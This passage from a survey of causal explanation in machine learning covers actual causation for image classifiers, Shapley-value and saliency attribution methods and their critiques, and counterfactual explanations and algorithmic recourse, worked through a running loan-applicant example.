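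Chockler and colleagues reply that a partly covered picture is a valid input, since real objects often block one another from view. This is convincing for a patch over part of a bus, but less so for a picture reduced to a tyre. Kelly and Chockler offer a better reply by allowing other kinds of mask, such as a second photograph, and defining explanations that must work under each of several masks. But their experiments used only black masks, so we don't know how much of a typical ReX explanation would remain with a different mask.

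Critics also object that ReX treats pixels as independent, although neighbouring pixels are strongly related. Chockler and Halpern addressed this in 2024 with an example of two coupled pixels, where turning on the first automatically turns off the second, and a network that labels the picture "active" if either is on. With power to both, the first pixel is on and the second is off. If the first lost power, the second would come on and the label would stay the same, so the first fails the but-for test. It is still an actual cause, because if we hold the second pixel off, as it actually was, turning off the first changes the label. They thought real pictures might well contain causal connections between pixels, and noted that no existing method dealt with them.

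By 2026 Chockler and colleagues had come to defend the assumption that pixels are causally independent as accurate. They argue that the network classifies data, and covering one pixel in a file does not change any other, so the pixels are correlated without causing one another. This is right for causes in the model, and by the same reasoning the fields of a loan application are independent. Dependence matters for causes in the world, such as changes to the scene in front of the camera.

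### Why is there no tumour?

A network that examines brain scans may output "no tumour", and a doctor may reasonably want to know why. Chockler and Halpern argue that Halpern's definition already covers explanations of absence. The explanation should consist of pixels whose values make "no tumour" very likely whatever the rest of the scan contains, and at least some of those pixels should belong to a set that we could change to get "tumour".

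Certainty is too much to ask here, so another version of the definition uses probabilities. An explanation has goodness (α, β) if it meets two conditions. Setting the pixels to their actual values must give the label with probability at least β. Among the cases where the pixels have those values and the network gives that label, the necessity clause must hold with probability at least α.

Fewer than one person in a hundred develops a brain tumour, so almost every scan from the general population gets the label "no tumour" whatever value a given pixel has. A single pixel could then score highly on both α and β yet explain nothing. Chockler and Halpern propose taking the probabilities from patients whose doctors suspect a tumour, and requiring values of α and β very close to 1. The explanation then has to include pixels from all the likely sites. Alternatively, we could restrict K to scans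 in which everything but the most suspicious regions is blank. Chockler and Halpern compare this to a radiologist who points at the worst-looking area and explains why it is not a tumour. Medical knowledge can also shorten the explanation. If tumours have a known minimum size, a net of healthy pixels with gaps smaller than that size is enough to rule them out.

Chockler and Halpern did not test these proposals on scans, and they point out that existing tools are badly suited to the task. The tools begin by ranking pixels, but a tumour could be anywhere, so every pixel matters equally to its absence. If the network labels a completely masked scan "no tumour", which seems likely, ReX's explanation will be the empty set, because no pixels are needed to produce the label.

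### Who chooses the variables?

All these definitions start from a list of variables, and a different list can give different causes. Suppose the lender's software combined savings and a guarantor into one field called "security". The software would still make the same decision about every applicant, but security would be a cause of the approval by itself. When savings and the guarantor were separate fields, they were a cause only together.

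Halpern sometimes relied on this freedom. In one example, five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. If the other four all disagree with the first, the first person's choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. The first two vote to go, the other three vote to stay, and they go. On Halpern's definition, all five votes are causes of the decision, including the three against it. Changing the second vote alone would not change the outcome, because the first voter would then face four opponents and win under the second rule. Changing the second and third votes together would produce a majority for staying, so the third person's vote to stay is part of a cause of going.

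Halpern agreed that this was the wrong answer and recommended adding variables to represent which rule had decided the vote. Beckers's own definition gives the right answer without them, which he counts in its favour. A definition is hard to refute if variables can be added until its answer looks right. In Halpern's defence, the rule that decided the vote is part of what happened, so a model that leaves it out is incomplete.

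The obvious variables in software are its input fields, and anyone who disagrees with an analyst's list of variables can rerun the test with a different one. The obvious variables in a photograph are its pixels, but people think about pictures in terms of objects such as tyres and windows. A doctor who wants an explanation in terms of lesions and tissue needs someone to decide which pixels count as a lesion, and two competent people may disagree.

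## Do feature scores and heat maps show causes?

Definitions of actual causation pick out sets of inputs, whereas the most popular explanation methods give every input feature a score. This score, called a feature attribution, is meant to show how much the feature contributed to the output. For photographs, researchers usually display the scores as a saliency map, a heat map over the image that highlights the pixels with high scores. Whether a high score means that a feature caused the output depends on how the method computes the score and on whether the reader means a cause in the model or in the world.

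### How saliency maps, LIME and SHAP work

*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) described one of the earliest and simplest saliency maps. If a model's score for a class were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would show how much that pixel matters. A deep network behaves approximately like a weighted sum for very small changes to a given picture. The weights in this approximation are derivatives, which measure how fast the class score changes as each pixel gets brighter. One backward pass through the network computes them all. To make the map, Simonyan and colleagues dropped the derivatives' signs and, for colour pictures, kept the largest value among the three colour channels at each pixel.

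A derivative describes the effect of a tiny intervention on one pixel, so it is a causal fact about the network, but it may reveal little about the effects of larger changes. For example, the lender that adds income to twice savings and approves scores of at least 100 would still refuse an applicant with a score of 90 after a tiny change to either field. Both derivatives of the decision are therefore zero, although 10 more in income would get her the loan. A later method, integrated gradients, covers a wider range of inputs by averaging the derivatives along a straight line from a baseline, such as a black picture, to the actual input. It then multiplies each feature's average by the difference between that feature's actual and baseline values.

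DARPA's call gave LIME as its example of model induction. LIME, described in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), explains a prediction in four steps.

1. Divide the input into parts a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels.
2. Create thousands of variants by deleting words or greying out patches at random.
3. Run the model on every variant.
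4. Fit a weighted sum of a few parts to the model's outputs, giving more importance to variants that resemble the original.

The fourth step looks for the simple model g that minimises

Σ_z π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g),

where f is the original model, π(z) is how close the variant z is to the original input, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. LIME's weights therefore summarise real experiments on the model, but only experiments with the chosen parts. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", Ribeiro and colleagues point out, greying out patches cannot explain why.

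SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows a method that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its members. Imagine the members joining one at a time, in every possible order. Each member's share is the average amount by which the earnings rise when he or she joins. In SHAP, the features are the team, and the earnings v(S) are the output we would expect if we knew only the features in the set S. With n features in a set N, the score of feature i is

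φᵢ = Σ_{S ⊆ N∖{i}} [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The scores add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output. Lundberg and Lee proved that no other additive scores meet three conditions: the scores must account for the whole output, absent features must score zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. LIME's scores don't meet all three conditions when it weights its variants in the usual way, but other weights make it produce Shapley values.

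Feature scores measure departures from the average. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 50 and savings of 15, for a total score of 80. The refused applicant has an income of 50 and savings of 20. If we fill in unknown fields with their averages, her savings get +10. Her income gets 0 because it is average, even though a higher income would have changed the decision.

### What should replace a missing feature?

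Most models cannot run with a field left blank, so to compute v(S) we have to fill in the features outside S. Suppose a lender's software receives two fields, x1 for a guarantor and x2 for savings, each 1 or 0. It approves everyone with a guarantor and ignores savings, so f(x1, x2) = x1. Half of real applicants have both a guarantor and savings, and the other half have neither. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use this function in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* to show that the scores depend on how we fill in the blanks.

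One option is conditioning, which fills in the unknown field from real applicants who share the known value. The other is intervention, which sets the known field and draws the unknown one from all applicants. For an applicant with (1,1), the expected outputs are:

| Known fields | Conditioning | Intervention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

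The two features can join in either order. With conditioning, each feature adds 0.5 if it joins first and nothing if it joins second, so each scores 0.25. Half the credit therefore goes to x2, which the software doesn't use. With intervention, x1 adds 0.5 in either order and x2 adds nothing, so they score 0.5 and 0.

Janzing and colleagues argue for intervention by distinguishing the inputs to an algorithm from the facts they record. A clerk can type 1 in the savings box without giving anyone savings. To explain the algorithm, we need to know only that its inputs cause its output, so we can ignore how savings and guarantors affect each other outside the computer. Setting some inputs therefore doesn't change the distribution of the others. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by conditioning, but because conditional expectations are hard to compute, they approximated them by assuming that features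 are independent, which gave the interventional quantity. Janzing and colleagues therefore thought that much of the software was right even though its theory was wrong, and that attempts to improve it with better conditional estimates were making it worse.

They also compared the two options on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone motion recordings, and reported that intervention came closer to the correct attributions. This evidence is weaker than it looks because they defined the correct attribution as a feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is what intervention gives for a linear model.

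The main objection to intervention is that it tests models on impossible cases. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, mention census records that combine "never married" with "husband". In the lender's example, intervention uses the software's answer for someone with savings and no guarantor, although no such applicant exists. The software does give that answer, but if it learned from real applicants, its training never checked how it handles such a case.

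Those cases also let us tell some models apart. A program that read only the savings field would make the same decision as the first program about every real applicant. Conditioning gives both programs the same scores, while intervention gives them opposite ones. An auditor needs intervention to find out which field a program reads, but conditioning is enough to find out which facts help predict its decisions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly recommends interventional scores for debugging and conditional ones for predictive importance. It describes this choice as often the most consequential one in Shapley-based attribution.

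### Shapley values that include causes in the world

An applicant may care less about the entries on her form than about what would have happened if her circumstances had been different. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) defines v(S) as the expected output after an intervention on the real-world features in S, do(X_S = x_S), whose effects then spread to the other features. Frye and colleagues keep conditioning but drop Shapley's requirement that all feature orders count equally. Their asymmetric values use only orders in which known causes come before their effects.

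For the applicant with (1,1), the scores of x1 and x2 now depend on why savings and guarantors go together:

| Version | Question it answers | Savings bring a guarantor | A guarantor brings savings | Both have a common cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional | How much does learning this fact change the output we expect? | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25 |
| Interventional | How much does this input field change the output? | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
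| Causal | How much would setting this feature in the world change the output, directly or through other features? | 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0 |
| Asymmetric | How much does this fact add once we know its causes? | 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0 | 0.25, 0.25 |

The versions also give different results in more ordinary cases. Suppose that, for applicants to the lender that adds income to twice savings, each extra thousand of income adds three hundred to savings. An applicant with an income of 60 and savings of 23 scores 106, which is 26 above the average. Her income accounts for 10 of the 26 points under interventional scores, 13 under causal scores and 16 under asymmetric scores. The software is the same in each case, but the versions differ in how much of the effect of savings they attribute to the income that produced them.

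Heskes and colleagues illustrate this with a model that predicts bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13 degrees, and the model predicted just over 6,000 rentals for each day. Interventional scores attributed both predictions to the temperature, in nearly the same way. Causal scores also attributed part of each prediction to the season, and so distinguished a cool autumn day from a mild winter one. Asymmetric scores attributed most of each prediction to the season.

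Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether people earn more than $50,000. Sex had a fairly small score under ordinary conditioning, but the largest score once they put age, sex, race and native country before features such as education, occupation and marital status. That may matter a great deal in a discrimination case, since a network can rely on the consequences of someone's sex while hardly using the sex field itself. But such asymmetric scores can be unstable. Heskes and colleagues give the example of a network with two independent inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, that outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. The inputs normally share the credit equally. If someone declares that the first precedes the second, the second gets all the credit, even if the first has no effect on it.

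Both versions are now available in standard software. *shapr* (2025) describes a package for R and Python that requires users to supply at least a partial causal order. For causal values, users must also state which groups of features have hidden common causes. The software cannot check these claims from the model. Even if the claims are correct, the scores concern the lender's decision, not whether the applicant would repay.

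### Testing heat maps by changing the game

Saliency maps became a common way to explain agents that play video games. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps to support claims about agents, 46 claims in all. Every claim relied on reading bright regions as the agent's focus, and 40 went on to explain its behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence. One claim was that an agent had noticed a diver but mistook it for an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues could not see how to test this.

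Atrey and colleagues, at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, which was also a partner in CAMEL, then tested three explanations of their own. They used three kinds of map: one based on derivatives, one that blurs small regions of the screen, and one that masks whole objects. All three alter pixels, which can produce screens that the game would never display. To test the explanations, they instead altered the state of the game and let the game draw the new screen. They reasoned that if an agent had learned a concept such as "tunnel", the bright region on the map should move with the tunnel.

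In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and can score many points by opening a tunnel to the top rows. The tunnel was bright on the heat map, which fits the popular belief that agents learn to aim at tunnels. It became less bright when the researchers shifted the bricks left and brighter when they shifted them right. Moving the ball and paddle as well did not restore the pattern.

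The second test used Amidar, the maze game whose agent had defeated CAMEL's software. In the heat maps, the displayed score was often as bright as the player's character, so the agent might have been using it to guide its route. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it at intervals, or replaced it with random numbers. The agent earned less, by amounts that depended on the change, but the score's brightness hardly differed. Differences in brightness correlated only weakly with differences in reward (0.04 to 0.27), and only one correlation was significant.

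The third explanation was that the agent watches for nearby enemies. It was based on enemies seeming brighter on the heat map when they were close. In 1,000 frames of ordinary play, Atrey and colleagues found no consistent relationship between distance and brightness. Two of the five enemies showed weak but significant correlations, in opposite directions. When the researchers moved enemies closer or further away, they found no significant effect on brightness.

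"Exploratory Not Explanatory" concludes that saliency maps are useful for exploring an agent's behaviour but cannot explain it by themselves. The Amidar result supports the more precise conclusion that a map can identify a cause of an agent's moves without showing how the agent uses it. The displayed score was such a cause, since changing it changed how well the agent played. Similarly, the Breakout maps may have been accurate for each screen, if the network responds differently to tunnels on the left and on the right. The tests refute the general rule that people inferred from the maps. They covered only a few hypotheses about two agents, but most of the 46 published claims had no such test at all.

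### Scrambling the network

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned. In one test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back until all the weights were random. In the other, they shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a new network to memorise them. A map that stays the same in these tests cannot help anyone debug the network.

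Maps of plain derivatives changed when the network was randomised, as they should. Grad-CAM's maps, which are coarser and come from one of the network's last layers, also changed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced almost the same maps from a randomised network as from a trained one. Guided Grad-CAM, which combines the two methods, did the same. Maps from integrated gradients still showed a recognisable bird after much of the network had become random, but the pattern of positive and negative scores had gone. Adebayo and colleagues also found that a simple edge detector, which uses no network, produced pictures much like some of the maps. A map can evidently look convincing because it traces the outline of the object.

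Later work has made these tests less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) combined several objects in each picture and let only one determine the label. Plain and guided backpropagation both passed, so a method's result depends partly on the task. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) covered the regions each map marked as important and measured the effect on the output. Guided backpropagation did much better than plain derivatives. The paper gives two reasons why this result differs from those of the randomization tests. The usual measure of similarity between maps is lowest for unrelated noise, so noisy methods score well. Also, when only the upper layers are random, the lower layers still discard the same information as before, and a faithful map should continue to show this. The second reason does not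 apply when every layer is random.

The test is still in use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity, along with newer variants such as one that averages over noisy copies of the input. It is best used to flag possible problems. A map that stays much the same after complete randomisation needs explaining, but passing the test does not show that a map is right, and the scores should not be used to rank methods.

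### Features that only cancel noise

A score can describe the model correctly and still mislead someone who wants to learn about the world. Suppose a disease and age both raise blood pressure, but the disease is equally common at all ages. A model that predicts the disease should subtract the effect of age from blood pressure. Age then improves the prediction even though age alone carries no information about the disease. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable.

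Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, start from a version with two features. Let z be 1 for sick patients and −1 for healthy ones, and let η be a disturbance unrelated to z that averages zero. The features are

x1 = z + η and x2 = η,

and the model x1 − x2 recovers z perfectly. For a sick patient with η = 3, the features are 4 and 3 and the output is 1. Interventional Shapley values are 4 for x1 and −3 for x2. The feature with no relationship to the disease has a score three times the size of the output.

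Wilming and colleagues based their proofs on a slightly more general model, in which the features have bell-shaped noise that may be correlated, and assumed the best possible linear classifier. Whenever the noise is correlated, this classifier gives x2 a non-zero weight, and they found that most of the popular methods they studied then give x2 importance. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) lists LIME, integrated gradients and both versions of SHAP among the methods affected. An earlier benchmark, *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021), found the same problem in experiments. The weights of a linear model also have this problem, so using a simple model does not avoid it.

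In the April 2026 revision of their paper, Haufe and colleagues conclude that such methods are not reliable for scientific discovery, choosing treatment targets, or checking a model against expert knowledge. A doctor who saw a high score for age might reject a good model, or start looking for a link between age and the disease. A high score for a protected characteristic such as sex is also ambiguous, because the model may be removing that characteristic's influence from another feature. Haufe and colleagues want researchers to state what question a method is meant to answer, then test the method on artificial data with known answers.

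These results depend on defining a feature as important only if it is statistically associated with the real outcome. By that definition, x2 should score zero. But editing only the x2 field changes the output, so x2 is a cause in the model. Changing the disturbance in the world, however, would change both features and leave the output the same. Asymmetric Shapley values, with the disturbance placed first, give x2 a score of 0 and x1 a score of 1. But computing these scores requires already knowing that x2 affects x1, which a scientist might have hoped to learn from them.

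### When scores are no better than guessing

Readers can expect too much from a feature score even when they ask only about the model. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim proved that scores from certain methods can do no better than random guessing at showing how the model's output responds to changes near the input. The theorem covers methods that are complete, meaning the scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and linear, meaning the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. The result holds when the model could be any member of a moderately rich class, such as neural networks.

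A feature's score may not show how changing that feature would affect the output. In a model with one feature, completeness requires the score to equal the output minus the baseline output. Suppose two lenders both give 90 points to an income of 50 and no points to the baseline income of zero. Income then gets a score of 90 in both cases, yet one lender might add points for a slightly higher income while the other deducts them. An applicant therefore can't tell from the score whether a pay rise would help.

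This is a worst-case result, so it does not show that SHAP misleads people about most networks in use. If we know that a lender uses a weighted sum, we can remove the doubt by running the formula once with a different income, and the scores are often informative too. But we can't tell from the scores alone whether a particular network is one of the bad cases. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out, which can work better than a complicated attribution method.

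### What the scores are good for

Defenders of these methods can accept most of the results above, because they mainly use the scores to find mistakes. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including two errors. Before seeing LIME's explanations, ten students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. Afterwards, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The change is large, although there was no comparison group and being asked twice may have led some students to reconsider.

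LIME also showed that a text classifier, which distinguished posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94 per cent accuracy, relied on words such as "Posting" from the message headers. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning used the explanations to choose words to delete, and the retrained classifiers did better on religious websites outside their training data. Even Afroogh and colleagues, who want the field to stop explaining black boxes after the fact, grant that the tools for doing so are useful for debugging.

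In both cases the scores suggested a hypothesis that someone could check. To find out whether snow matters, we can paste snow behind a husky and run the classifier again. Atrey and colleagues thought saliency maps should be used this way, which doesn't require every score to be right. If somebody does the check, a false lead only wastes some time.

The defenders' stronger reply is that an interventional score is itself a causal fact. It averages the changes in the output that would follow from setting an input, and is computed by running the model. Karimi (2026) argues in *Position* that all questions in XAI are really causal and that answering them requires the true causal model of the relevant system. He classes LIME, SHAP and saliency maps as methods for asking how a model turns inputs into outputs. The software itself is the causal model for that question, so interventional scores need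 no assumptions about causes in the world.

The reply works for interventional SHAP if the user knows what the average is over, but not for conditional SHAP, which can give a nonzero score to a field the software never reads. An average over many possible changes is also a poor guide to any one of them, so a loan applicant who has a score of 90 and needs 100 would do better to ask which changes would raise her score to 100.

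## What would have to change to get a different decision?

An applicant who has been refused a loan wants to know what would have got it approved. A score that shows how much each feature contributed may be of little use to her, but a counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have led to a different output, such as "With savings of 25 instead of 20, you would have been approved."

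### The smallest change that flips the output

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed telling people the smallest change that would have led to a different decision. They thought an explanation should help someone understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one next time, and that none of these requires describing the model's inner workings. Companies want to keep these workings secret, and few applicants could follow them.

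To find the change, a program starts from the actual inputs x and looks for new inputs x′ that minimise

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here f is the model, y′ is the output the person wants, d measures how far the new inputs are from the actual ones, and λ sets how heavily missing y′ counts. The program solves the problem repeatedly, raising λ each time, until the output is close enough to y′. This search is much like training a network, except that it adjusts the inputs and keeps the weights fixed, so the same software can do both.

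For the distance, Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ_k |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k,

where MAD_k, the median absolute deviation, is the typical gap between people's values for feature k and the median value. A change of a given size counts for less in a feature that varies a lot. Adding up the changes without squaring them also tends to leave most features as they were, which makes for a shorter explanation.

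Our applicant has an income of 50 and savings of 20. The score is income plus twice savings, so the applicant scores 90 and needs 100. If the median absolute deviation is 10 for income and 5 for savings, raising income by 10 gives a distance of 10/10 = 1.

Wachter and colleagues tried the method on a small network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and score on the LSAT, the entrance exam. They asked what would have to change for each student to get an average prediction. With an ordinary squared distance, some answers were absurd, such as a race of 0.3 on a scale where 0 meant white and 1 meant black. When they used the distance above and restricted race to its two real values, the answers made sense but were disturbing. One black student would have had an average prediction if they had been white and had scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the LSAT.

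That answer shows that the network's prediction depended on race. The explanations for white students did not mention race, but Wachter and colleagues warn that this does not mean race was irrelevant to those students' predictions, since a counterfactual shows only some of the factors behind a decision.

The method assumes that each input can change while all the others stay the same. Wachter and colleagues made this assumption knowingly. They wanted people to be able to check their files for mistakes, and a clerk's error in one field usually doesn't affect the others. They also thought companies would find it extremely hard to build an accurate causal model and explain it to the public.

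### How large a pay rise does the applicant need?

The assumption causes trouble when someone wants to act on the explanation. If the applicant's savings stay at 20, she needs 10 more in income. But her savings depend on her income through S = 0.3I + 5, so each extra thousand of income adds 1.6 points to her score, and a rise of 6.25 is enough. That would bring her income to 56.25 and her savings to 21.875, for a score of 56.25 + 2 × 21.875 = 100. The pay rise in the counterfactual explanation is therefore 60 per cent larger than the one she needs.

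Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, therefore look for the cheapest action instead of the nearest set of inputs. Their method chooses a set of interventions A to

minimise cost(A; x), subject to h(x_A) ≠ h(x),

where h is the model's decision and x_A is the person's situation after the interventions have had their effects. They work out x_A using Pearl's three steps of abduction, action and prediction. For our applicant, the first step gives the 5 in her savings equation, the second sets her income to 56.25, and the third calculates her new savings and score.

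*Algorithmic Recourse: From Counterfactual Explanations to Interventions* proves that someone who changes only the features named in a counterfactual explanation will, in general, end up in the situation it describes only if those features do not affect any others. It also proves that the intervention requiring the least effort never requires more effort than the action suggested by the counterfactual explanation, as long as both are feasible.

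Ignoring side effects can also make advice fail altogether. Karimi and colleagues give the example of rice farmers who are told that a paddy at a higher altitude would yield more. Moving uphill also lowers the temperature, which may cancel the benefit. Similarly, suppose our applicant finds a job that pays 10 more, but moving to the new city lowers her savings by 5. Her score is then 60 + 2 × 15 = 90, the same as before.

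In a test on German credit records, a model classed a 32-year-old man as a risky customer for a loan of 1,938 over 24 months. Under the nearest counterfactual, he would have to wait six years. Under the causal method, he would have to wait one year and ask for 800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. Karimi and colleagues estimated that this would take 42 per cent less effort. Across 50 such people, actions based on counterfactual explanations required on average 39 per cent more effort than those from the causal method when the model was a logistic regression, and 65 per cent more when it was a decision tree. These figures were calculated without anyone following the advice, and they depend on how the researchers weighed a year's wait against a smaller loan and on causal equations they estimated by linear regression.

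The recommendation also depends on how we model the action. Pearl's standard intervention sets savings to a value and cuts their link with income. But an applicant who accepts money from a relative will presumably go on saving part of her salary, so Karimi and colleagues also allow interventions that add to a variable and leave its usual causes in place. With a pay rise of 5, our applicant's savings would grow to 21.5, and a gift of 1 would bring her score to 55 + 2 × 22.5 = 100. If we ignored the link, we would tell her to find 2.5 instead of 1.

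### When the causal model is only partly known

All of this assumes that we know the equation for her savings. As we saw earlier, her file fits S = 0.5I − 5 equally well, and with that equation a pay rise of 5 would be enough. If the lender recommended that rise and the true coefficient on income was 0.3, she would come back with a score of 98 and the lender would refuse her again.

Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, proved that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations. They offer two ways to find actions that will probably work. One considers many possible equations and weights them by how plausible they are given the data. Suppose each extra 1,000 of income is equally likely to add 100, 300 or 500 to savings. A pay rise of 6,250 would succeed in two of the three cases, and a rise of 8,340 would succeed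 in all three. The applicant can decide how much extra effort the added certainty is worth.

The other method needs only a diagram of what affects what, with no assumptions about the form of the equations. It estimates the average effect of an action on people similar to the applicant. This makes the recommendation less personal, because she may not respond as they do on average. In tests, both methods gave more reliable recommendations than methods that treated a single estimated model as correct. According to *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a review by Chou and colleagues, those tests used synthetic data, for which researchers know the true equations because they wrote them.

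One might conclude that it is safer to do without a causal model. But advice that ignores causes also rests on a causal assumption, namely that the features do not affect one another or that people can hold the rest of their lives fixed at no cost. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera argue that this may give people a false sense that the advice is guaranteed to work. They would keep counterfactual explanations for checking data and testing models, and would call them "contrastive", since in Pearl's framework a counterfactual includes the knock-on effects. Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, use the word in the same way. (In this usage it is broader than the contrastive explanations of the diagnosis literature, which name the features to change but not their new values.)

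### Which changes should a lender recommend?

Often there is no single smallest change. With the distances above, our applicant could gain 10 in income, 5 in savings, or 4 in income and 3 in savings, and each change has a distance of exactly 1. If savings varied a little less among applicants, the income gain would be nearest, and if they varied a little more, the savings gain would be, even though her own circumstances would be the same. For photographs, the nearest change may be worthless, because the same search produces adversarial examples, whose alterations are barely visible.

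Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several varied counterfactuals. This helps, but someone must still choose which ones to give. A causal model does not determine that choice, just as it does not determine whether to blame the gardener or the Queen for the dead flowers. If the lender chooses, it may favour changes that suit its own interests.

Some changes are also impossible. In *Explainable AI and Causal Understanding*, Baron (2023) imagines a loan applicant, Sara, who would have got the loan if she had earned 4,000 more, saved 4,000 more, or been six years younger. A program can rule out changes to age, but Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera show that the list of permitted changes needs more care when features affect one another. An applicant cannot set her credit score directly, but it may rise if she saves more, so the program should let it change as a result of other actions.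 If race cannot change, neither can anything that determines it, such as birthplace.

A filter like this is sensible for giving advice, but it can hide discrimination from anyone checking for it. If the program never reports changes to race, a refused applicant will not find out that race affected the result.

Lenders also update their models. Suppose our applicant spends a year getting her income up to 56.25, and by then the lender requires 105 points. She has followed the advice and still does not get the loan. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) is about this problem. The formulas above do not address it because they treat the model as fixed, and Wachter and colleagues promised only advice "based on the current decision-making model". Aiming for a score well above the threshold would protect her against small updates but take more effort. A lender could also promise to honour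 its advice for a year, but it would then have to lend to some people who were bad risks according to its newer model.

Finally, a change that flips the decision may not affect the outcome the model is supposed to predict, as when our applicant borrows savings from her brother for a day. In Wachter and colleagues' second example, a network predicted the risk of diabetes, and one explanation gave the insulin level a woman would need for a risk score of 0.51. A drug that altered her insulin reading would change the prediction but might not affect her disease. Bjøru and colleagues point out that a model's inputs always cause its prediction but rarely cause the outcome it predicts. Often the outcome causes the inputs, as an illness causes symptoms, or both have a common cause.

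The last two problems are connected, and *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) treats them together. If many applicants borrow money for a day to raise their savings, savings will stop predicting repayment, and a lender that retrains its model on the new records will give them less weight. Advice that makes people better able to repay is more likely to still work after the model is retrained. To identify such advice, however, the lender needs to know what causes repayment, which is harder to establish than how income affects savings. Applicants and lenders may also want different things, since an applicant who urgently needs the money may be happy with advice that only changes the decision.

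Explanations can also mislead people who don't intend to act on them. People commonly use counterfactuals to express causes. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) therefore ask whether reading a counterfactual explanation of a prediction leads people to form unjustified beliefs about causes in the world, and whether a correction could prevent this. The woman in the diabetes example could easily conclude that insulin readings cause diabetes.

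### Do counterfactual explanations identify causes in the model?

Chou and colleagues also doubted that counterfactual explanations reliably identify causes even inside the model. They argued that the methods had developed without any account of what makes one thing a cause of another, and so might pick up spurious correlations instead. Baron tested this using the philosopher James Woodward's definition of a direct cause. By this definition, X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some intervention on X would change Y while all the other variables in the set are held fixed.

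By this standard, a counterfactual explanation always gives some causal information about the model. If changing savings alone flips the output, savings are a cause. If the explanation changes income and marital status together, we can treat the pair as a single variable, and that variable is a cause. Baron then calls income and marital status parts of a cause.

But the information may be incomplete. The search returns only the nearest changes, and those further away may involve other causes. Baron imagines a bank whose model uses race. The bank deliberately designs its distance measure so that a change of race always counts as further away than a change in income, savings or debt. Alex, an applicant who suspects that his race counted against him, will receive a list of true counterfactuals that never mentions race. He needs a complete list of causes to know whether the decision is worth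 contesting.

Baron proposes giving people two lists. One contains every cause and part of a cause of the output, perhaps in a searchable database, so that they can contest the decision. The other contains a few counterfactuals they could realistically act on. He leaves open whether anyone could compute the complete list. Sara's application has six fields, which makes 63 groups of fields to test, each with many possible values, and the number of groups doubles with every extra field.

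Baron's definition of "part of a cause" also needs tightening. Suppose the application form asks for the applicant's favourite colour and the model ignores the answer. Changing income and favourite colour together would flip the output, so the pair counts as a cause, and colour could count as part of one. A search for the nearest change avoids this mistake, because changing the colour adds distance without affecting the output, but Baron's complete list doesn't favour near changes. Halpern's minimality condition would exclude the colour. The list would then contain only the contrastive explanations from the diagnosis literature, which solvers can already enumerate for small models.

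Karimi argues that explainable AI needs causal models, and cites Chou and colleagues and Baron in support. He says they criticise counterfactual methods for a lack of causal grounding that leads to spurious correlations and incomplete explanations. Baron did find counterfactual explanations incomplete, but his main result contradicts the charge of spurious correlation, at least for causes in the model. Defenders of the original proposal can also reply that Wachter and colleagues never claimed completeness. That is fair, but it does not help Alex if the bank's list is all he gets.

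### The right to an explanation in EU law

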